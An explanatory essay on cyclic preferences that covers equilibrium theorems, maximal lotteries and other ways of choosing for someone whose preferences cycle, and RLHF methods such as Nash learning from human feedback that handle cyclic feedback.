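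In 1975 the economists Wayne Shafer and Hugo Sonnenschein proved that an equilibrium exists under three main conditions, none of which is transitivity or completeness:

- Each player's set of actions is closed, bounded and convex, where convex means that any mixture of two available actions is also available.
- Preferences are continuous, so a player who prefers y to x still does after a small enough change in x, in y or in what the others do.
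- No action is a mixture of actions that the player prefers to it.

The proof gives each alternative y a score, which measures how much the situation could change before the player stopped preferring y to its current action. The score is zero if the player doesn't prefer y. If a player prefers anything to its current action, it prefers all of its highest-scoring alternatives, because their scores are positive.

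Several alternatives may tie for the highest score, with gaps between them, so the proof next adds all their mixtures to make the set convex. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires convex sets, then guarantees a situation in which every player's action is a mixture of its own highest-scoring alternatives. If a player still preferred something else, its current action would be a mixture of actions it prefers to the current one. The third condition rules this out, so no player prefers another action and the situation is an equilibrium.

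Shafer and Sonnenschein also allowed each player's options to depend on what the others do, as a shopper's options depend on prices, so the method works for markets as well as games. Skew-symmetric bilinear preferences over lotteries satisfy the theorem's conditions on preferences even when they contain cycles. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that follows Tversky's threshold rule, because the rule is not continuous. A tiny change in a probability can push a difference over the threshold and reverse the choice.

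### A player who dislikes mixing

In 1990 the economist Vincent Crawford showed that a game may have no equilibrium when players violate independence, even if their rankings of lotteries are complete and transitive.

Suppose a trader can smuggle goods or import them legally. Smuggling earns him 10 if the border guard stays at home and 0 if she patrols, while importing legally always earns him 4. The guard loses 1 if she patrols and 2 if she stays at home while he smuggles. No pair of definite actions is an equilibrium. If he smuggles, she should patrol, and if she patrols, he should import legally. But if he imports legally, she should stay at home, and if she stays at home, he should smuggle.

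If both care only about averages, they have an equilibrium in mixed strategies. He smuggles half the time, which makes her indifferent, and she patrols 60% of the time, which makes him indifferent.

But suppose the trader is cautious and scores each lottery by its mean minus half its standard deviation. If the guard stays at home 64% of the time, smuggling has a mean of 6.4 and a standard deviation of 4.8, so its score is 4, the same as legal trade. If his preferences satisfied independence, he would also be indifferent between either option and a coin toss between the two. But the coin toss gives him 10 with probability 0.32, 0 with probability 0.18 and 4 with probability 0.5. Its mean is 5.2 and its standard deviation is 3.6, so its score is 3.4.

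At this patrol rate, the smuggler would rather do either thing for certain than toss a coin. At any patrol rate, every mixture scores lower than the better of the two actions, so he never mixes. The guard will mix only if the smuggler smuggles exactly half the time, so the game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. The smuggler's best actions do not form a convex set, because smuggling and legal trade can both be best while every mixture of them is worse. This scoring rule is crude, since it rates a free 10% chance of winning 10 as worse than nothing, but Crawford's result requires only that a player dislike mixing.

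Crawford solved this by treating the probabilities as beliefs rather than deliberate randomising. The guard thinks there is an even chance that the trader will smuggle, and the trader thinks there is a 64% chance that the guard will stay at home. Each then takes a definite action that is best given those beliefs. This kind of equilibrium exists even when players dislike mixing. But if they play every day, the guard may notice a pattern in the trader's actions and stop thinking the odds are even.

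### What the other side needs to know

The guard doesn't need an equilibrium if she can predict how the trader responds. Suppose she can commit to a patrol rate and publish it. If he has always traded legally when she patrolled more than 36% of the time and smuggled when she patrolled less, she should patrol slightly more than 36% of the time. She doesn't have to know why he responds this way. Similarly, the gym can set its fees from forecasts of visits and cancellations, and the dean can order his offers by predicting the responses to them.

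The lone trader in Laibson's example needs to know the consumer's preferences, because his profit depends on finding the least she will accept in trades she has never made. The existence theorems also rely on preferences, because they depend on what players would want in every possible situation, including ones that never arise. Laibson and Yariv's theorem doesn't require anyone to know a particular consumer's preferences, because the prices that rival traders offer protect her.

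The guard's forecast may fail when the rules change. Suppose the government introduces a fine, so that the trader now loses 5 if she catches him smuggling. If he uses the cautious score, she can deter him by patrolling just over 20% of the time. But he may instead care only about averages and overestimate the patrol rate by two thirds, so that 36% seemed like 60% to him. In that case, she has to patrol just over 24% of the time. Both explanations fit everything he did before the fine. If she assumes the first when the second is true, and patrols 22% of the time, he will smuggle every day.

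## Choosing on behalf of an agent whose preferences cycle

Someone who chooses on another person's behalf usually tries to pick what that person likes best. If that person's preferences form a cycle, there is no best-liked option. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to book one of three weekend trips, A, B or C. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, with strengths v(A, B) = 1, v(B, C) = 2 and v(C, A) = 3. Whichever trip he books, she would prefer a different one.

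Someone choosing a trip for a person whose preferences cycle could pick one at random, rely only on the comparisons that pass a consistency test, or repair the person's preferences so that they form a ranking.

### A lottery that no option beats

Suppose the assistant draws the trip at random, with a 1/3 chance of A, a 1/2 chance of B and a 1/6 chance of C. If she compares lotteries by averaging v, we can check this one against each trip:

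- Against A: 1/3 × 0 + 1/2 × (−1) + 1/6 × 3 = 0
- Against B: 1/3 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 + 1/6 × (−2) = 0
- Against C: 1/3 × (−3) + 1/2 × 2 + 1/6 × 0 = 0

She is indifferent between the lottery and each trip, so no trip beats it, and neither does any other lottery over the three trips. Economists call such a lottery maximal.

In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the strength of preference between the other two, which gives 2 : 3 : 1 here. If she came to prefer C to A even more strongly, the assistant would book B more often, because C would then compare more favourably with the original lottery, and B is the trip she prefers to C.

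Some maximal lottery exists for any finite set of options. Let V(p, q) be her average strength of preference for lottery p over lottery q. Imagine a game in which one player picks p, the other picks q, and the second pays the first V(p, q). By John von Neumann's minimax theorem,

max_p min_q V(p, q) = min_q max_p V(p, q).

If w is this number, the first player can guarantee winning at least w, and the second can guarantee winning at least −w. Because V(p, q) = −V(q, p), the game is the same for both players, so the two guarantees must be equal. Then w = −w, so w = 0. The first player therefore has a lottery p with V(p, q) ≥ 0 for every q, including any q that gives a single option for certain.

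A single option is a maximal lottery only if no other option beats it, a fact that *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) uses in its proofs. Each trip in the cycle loses to another, so the assistant has to randomise.

The argument relies on her comparing lotteries by averaging v. If she dislikes gambling, as the cautious smuggler did, she may like the lottery less than any of the trips.

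The assistant also has to know the values of v. Suppose he knows only that v(C, A) is either 1 or 3. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses the lottery with the best worst case over all the possible values. Here that lottery gives A a probability of 1/3, B 5/12 and C 1/4, and no trip can beat it by more than 1/6. If he instead chose a lottery by assuming that v(C, A) was 1, and the true value was 3, C would beat his lottery by 1.

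### From elections to search engines

Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984 independently proposed maximal lotteries as a way to settle elections. In an election, v(x, y) is the share of voters who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) uses the same method to compare AI agents.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) that, given some basic requirements, only this method meets two conditions: if two separate groups of voters would both accept a lottery, the combined group must accept it too, and adding variants of one option must not change the probabilities of the others. These are good reasons to use the method for a committee, but they carry less weight for one person, whose v measures how strongly she feels rather than how many people agree with her.

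The condition about variants matters for the assistant's choice too. One simpler rule is to choose the option that beats the most others (the Copeland winner). Another is to choose the option with the best average result against the others (the Borda winner). Each trip beats one other, so the Copeland rule gives a three-way tie. Under the Borda rule, B and C tie because their values of v each add up to 1, against −2 for A. Now suppose a second company offers a trip identical to A. C beats both copies, so it wins outright under both rules, although nothing she cares about has changed. The maximal lottery divides A's 1/3 between the two copies and leaves the probabilities of B and C unchanged.

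Computer scientists needed something similar for dueling bandits, a problem in which a program learns by comparing two actions at a time. For example, a search engine can mix the results of two ranking methods and see which method's results the user prefers. Most earlier work assumed that one action beats all the others. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) dropped this assumption and aimed for a "von Neumann winner", a random choice with at least an even chance of beating any action. This is another name for a maximal lottery. Suppose each unit of v adds 5 percentage points to an even chance. The client then picks A over B 55% of the time, B over C 60% and C over A 65%, and the lottery wins exactly half its duels against each trip.

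The choice of rule may matter less in practice than the example with the copies suggests. In 94.2% of the preference matrices studied in *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015), every Copeland winner also had positive probability in the von Neumann winner.

### Wanting to swap after the draw

One objection to the lottery is that the client will be unhappy with whatever trip the assistant draws. If he draws A, she will ask for C. But she would also be unhappy with any trip he booked without a draw. If he booked C outright, she would ask for B, which she already preferred before he booked. With the lottery, there is at least no alternative she prefers until he makes the draw.

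Suppose he lets her swap once after the draw. She will exchange A for C, B for A, and C for B, so her chances become 1/2 for A, 1/6 for B and 1/3 for C. Compared with C for certain, this is worth 1/2 × (−3) + 1/6 × 2 = −7/6. So before the draw she prefers C for certain to the lottery with a right to swap, and her own preferences give her a reason to agree in advance that the draw is final. She may not find that reason persuasive afterwards, so the method works only if one of them can stick to the plan.

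Brandl and colleagues think lotteries are easier to accept when the choice recurs, as when coworkers decide where to have lunch every day. For a single choice, risk-averse people may prefer a sure outcome. They also suggest reading the probabilities as shares of time or money. Over six weekends, the client could take trip A twice, B three times and C once. This avoids a random draw, but it assumes that she values taking trip A on a third of her weekends the way she values a 1/3 chance of taking it.

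### Choices that never conflict

The assistant could instead look for the parts of her behaviour that don't conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, say that x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available. This must hold for every menu that contains both options, and under every condition that could affect her choice but shouldn't matter to the assistant, such as the order in which the options are listed.

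They apply it to a cycle like the client's. Suppose she also chooses A when she sees all three trips. She never takes B when A is available, or C when B is available, so A P* B and B P* C. But she takes C over A when those are the only two trips, and A over C when B is also available, so P* doesn't rank A and C. If all three trips are available, the assistant should book A. If B sells out, both A and C are acceptable.

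P* cannot contain a cycle if it covers choices from every menu. Suppose A P* B, B P* C and C P* A. She has to choose something from the menu of all three, but P* implies that she never chooses A when C is available, B when A is available, or C when B is available. The same argument works for a cycle of any length.

The proof depends on her choice from the full menu of three trips. If the assistant has seen only her choices between pairs, P* is just the original cycle and doesn't help him choose. If he has seen her choose from all three, he can book the trip she chose and hardly needs P*. And if her choice from the full menu varies, so that she sometimes picks each trip, P* gives him no basis for choosing among them.

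This caution is deliberate, because Bernheim and Rangel prove that any relation that settled more comparisons would sometimes imply that a person could have improved on her own choice. One of their examples is a shopper who picks strawberry jam over any other single flavour but buys nothing when she faces thirty flavours. Buying strawberry and buying nothing then both count as acceptable when she faces the thirty, since her choices don't show whether she dislikes the jam or the crowded shelf.

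A helper can settle more comparisons by excluding some of the agent's choices, such as those she made while someone was trying to confuse her. Bernheim and Rangel allow this but want the helper to state and justify his reasons. If the assistant excludes her choice of C over A, then A P* C holds and the cycle disappears, but this result depends on his decision to exclude that choice.

### Comparisons that no third option contradicts

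Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, starts from the assumption that the person has a true ranking and that her mistakes have produced the cycle. His rule needs only her choices between pairs. It keeps "x is at least as good as y" if, for every option z,

z ≿ x implies z ≿ y, and y ≿ z implies x ≿ z.

In other words, anything at least as good as x must also be at least as good as y, and if y is at least as good as something, x must be too. He proved that this is the only rule that satisfies six conditions, one of which is that it keeps any preference that belongs to no cycle.

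The rule keeps none of the client's preferences. She prefers C to A but not to B, so the rule drops her preference for A over B. It drops the other two preferences in the same way. Adding a fourth trip, D, that she likes less than all the others would help a little, because the core would keep her preference for each of the other trips over D. The assistant would then know only that it should not book D.

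The rule can recover a good deal from a longer list. In one of Nishimura's examples, someone prefers higher numbers to lower ones, except that she prefers the lowest to the highest. With the numbers 1 to 10, the core keeps her ranking of 2 to 9, or 28 of the 45 comparisons, even though every preference she has belongs to some cycle. But it doesn't rank 1 or 10 against any other number, so a helper still can't rule out giving her a 1.

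How many of the agent's preferences the core keeps depends on the kind of mistake she makes. If she has a utility for each option but can't notice small differences, the core recovers her full ranking, as long as her utilities vary continuously and over a wide enough range. But for the threshold rule on Tversky's five gambles, it drops all ten comparisons, because each gamble beats two others and loses to two in a symmetrical pattern. For a regretful agent, it always keeps the preference for a gamble that pays at least as much as another in every state and more in some.

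Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018) apply a related rule to lotteries in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*. They look for the largest part of someone's preferences that is transitive, satisfies independence and fits reasonably well with the rest.

### Repairing the preferences

If the assistant wants a complete ranking, he has to change something. Reversing any one of the client's three preferences is enough:

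| Preference he reverses | New ranking | Strength he overrules |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A | 1 |
| B over C | C, A, B | 2 |
| C over A | A, B, C | 3 |

Every repair changes one preference, so counting changes doesn't help him choose between them. If he also counts strength, he should reverse her weakest preference, A over B, and book B. But a small change in the strength of her preferences can change which option he books. If v(A, B) were 2.1, her weakest preference would be B over C, and he would book C every time. The maximal lottery would change only gradually, to about 28% for A, 42% for B and 30% for C.

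The rule of overruling as little as possible comes from the assistant, and the client may not share it. She might think that her mild preference for A over B is well considered, and that her strong preference for C over A comes from a clever advertisement. Her preferences can't determine the best repair, because ranking the three possible results would rely on the same preferences that need repairing. He can show her the cycle and ask which preference she would give up. If she answers, the repair will express her judgement rather than his.

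The other kind of repair makes her preferences depend on context, for example by relabelling each trip to include the alternative it is offered against. This makes her preferences coherent, but it doesn't help him decide what to book, and an exploiter could still take her money.

Bernheim and Rangel explain why such a description is often useless to a helper. If a person would choose a red car over a green one, a planner can give her the red one, because its colour doesn't depend on who chooses. But "home, after turning down the mountains" describes a choice as well as a result. When the planner chooses for her, she hasn't turned anything down, so her own choices no longer apply directly to the planner's decision.

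Sometimes choosing on an agent's behalf removes the reason for the cycle. Maurice preferred mountaineering to staying at home only because he didn't want to look like a coward. If his doctor decides that he should stay at home, nobody can accuse him of cowardice, so he no longer has that reason to prefer mountaineering. The context of a choice is worth including when it reflects something Maurice cares about, but the helper should then ask whether that context still holds when someone else chooses for him.

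### Training a language model on cyclic feedback

Developers of language models face the helper's problem on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. The reward model usually gives each response y a single Bradley–Terry score, r(y).

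The response with the higher score always has the better predicted chance of winning, so these scores can't represent a cycle. Suppose people compare each pair of responses A, B and C equally often, and prefer A to B 55% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 65%. The best fit gives B and C the same score and A a lower one. For those three comparisons, it predicts 45%, 50% and 55%, each 10 points too low. A language model that maximised this score would never produce A, although people prefer A to B more often than not.

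Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without the score. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, describe its goal as finding the language model π that does best against its strongest rival:

max_π min_π′ P(π beats π′).

This is the game from the minimax proof, so the solution is a maximal lottery over responses. A language model can play it directly because it already draws its responses at random. In one training method, self-play preference optimisation, the model competes against itself. Each round raises the probability of the responses that beat the current model most often:

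new π(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(η × P(y beats π)),

where η sets the size of the step.

The developers still need predictions for pairs of responses that nobody has compared. Zhang and colleagues' general preference model gives each response a list of numbers, g(y), instead of one score. The strength of the preference for y over y′ is g(y)ᵀ W g(y′), where the matrix W makes the result change sign when the responses are swapped. With two numbers per response, we can picture each response as an arrow on a clock face that beats every arrow less than half a turn clockwise from it. Three evenly spaced arrows then form a cycle.

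But no fourth arrow can beat all three, because they don't fit into half a turn. Huang and colleagues prove that longer lists can represent a cycle together with a response that beats everything in it, but that for any fixed length, some cycles leave no room for such a response. They therefore add a score back in:

s(y, y′) = [r(y) − r(y′)] + g(y)ᵀ W g(y′).

For example, the client's strengths of preference among the trips are 1, 2 and 3, which average 2. If the cyclic part is 2 at each step, the remainders are −1, 0 and 1. These form the transitive part because they are the differences between scores of −2/3 for A and 1/3 each for B and C. A response that is better than all the others can get a high enough score to outweigh any cycle among the others.

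With the setting Huang and colleagues mainly used, the first round of training gives the transitive part twice its normal weight and ignores the cyclic part, and later rounds move both towards their normal weights. They prove that the average of the models from all rounds approaches the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds.

On artificial data with three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all, the combined model found the best response faster than the general preference model and was more accurate in the end. The results on ordinary data are more modest. On RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick out good answers, average accuracy was as follows:

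| Language model underneath | Bradley–Terry | Best general preference model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise the questions with several equally good answers, where the combined model on Llama scored 74.51% and both rivals scored 73.53%. But these percentages fit a set of 102 questions, so the difference would be a single question.

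The gains after training a language model were larger. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the full method had a win rate of 46.8% with the Gemma preference model, compared with 40.9% for training on Bradley–Terry scores and 42.1% for the general preference model. But on a test of longer conversations with the Llama preference model, keeping the weights fixed did slightly better in the second round, scoring 8.42 to the full method's 8.14.

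These results show that the method can produce better responses, but not that it does so by handling cycles. GPT models judged the responses, and Arena-Hard compares each model with one fixed opponent, so it doesn't test whether a third model would beat both. A clean split also requires the lists g(y) to average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the "cyclic" part probably included some ordinary ranking too.

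It also matters whether the cycle that training preserves belongs to individual users or only to the population. Dudík and colleagues note that a population's preferences may cycle even when no single user's do. A model that plays the maximal lottery treats all users alike. If the request shows which kind of user is asking, a model that uses this information can give each user the response they like best.

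### Matching the method to the cause

Suppose the assistant has asked the client about each pair of trips 20 times. She picked A over B 11 times, B over C 12 times and C over A 13 times.

If the cycle comes from error, she has a ranking and his job is to find it. If she errs equally often on every pair, the most likely ranking is the one that agrees with the most answers. B over C over A agrees with 34 of the 60, and C over A over B agrees with 32. At the best-fitting error rate of 43%, the first ranking is only about 1.7 times as likely as the second. The repair that looked best in the table is therefore little better than a guess, and he should ask her again under better conditions before relying on it.

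The same answers could come from a mixture of orderings. Suppose she draws one of these rankings each day:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A over B over C | 35% |
| B over C over A | 25% |
| C over A over B | 20% |
| C over B over A | 20% |

She has a favourite trip on any given day, so he should ask her which it is on the day of travel. If he has to book earlier, he might imitate her by drawing a ranking himself and booking the trip at the top. He would then book A 35% of the time, B 25% and C 40%, but always booking C would win about 53% of duels against this method. The maximal lottery avoids this problem. If he knows how much money each trip is worth to her on each kind of day, he can skip the lottery and book the trip with the highest average value.

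If her answers instead follow a stable rule, there is no underlying ranking to recover. When she gives the same cyclic answers every time and stands by them after he points out the cycle, he overrules her if he repairs them. Her own choice from all three trips is then the best guide. If he can't get it, the maximal lottery is a reasonable substitute, as long as she doesn't mind gambling and he has measured how strong her preferences are.

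He should also find out why she follows the rule. If she ignores small price differences only to save effort, she may be glad to have someone add them up. If her preferences cycle because she fears regret, he can ask whether she wants to hear about the other trips. If she doesn't, he can compare the trips on their own merits and tell her only where she is going.
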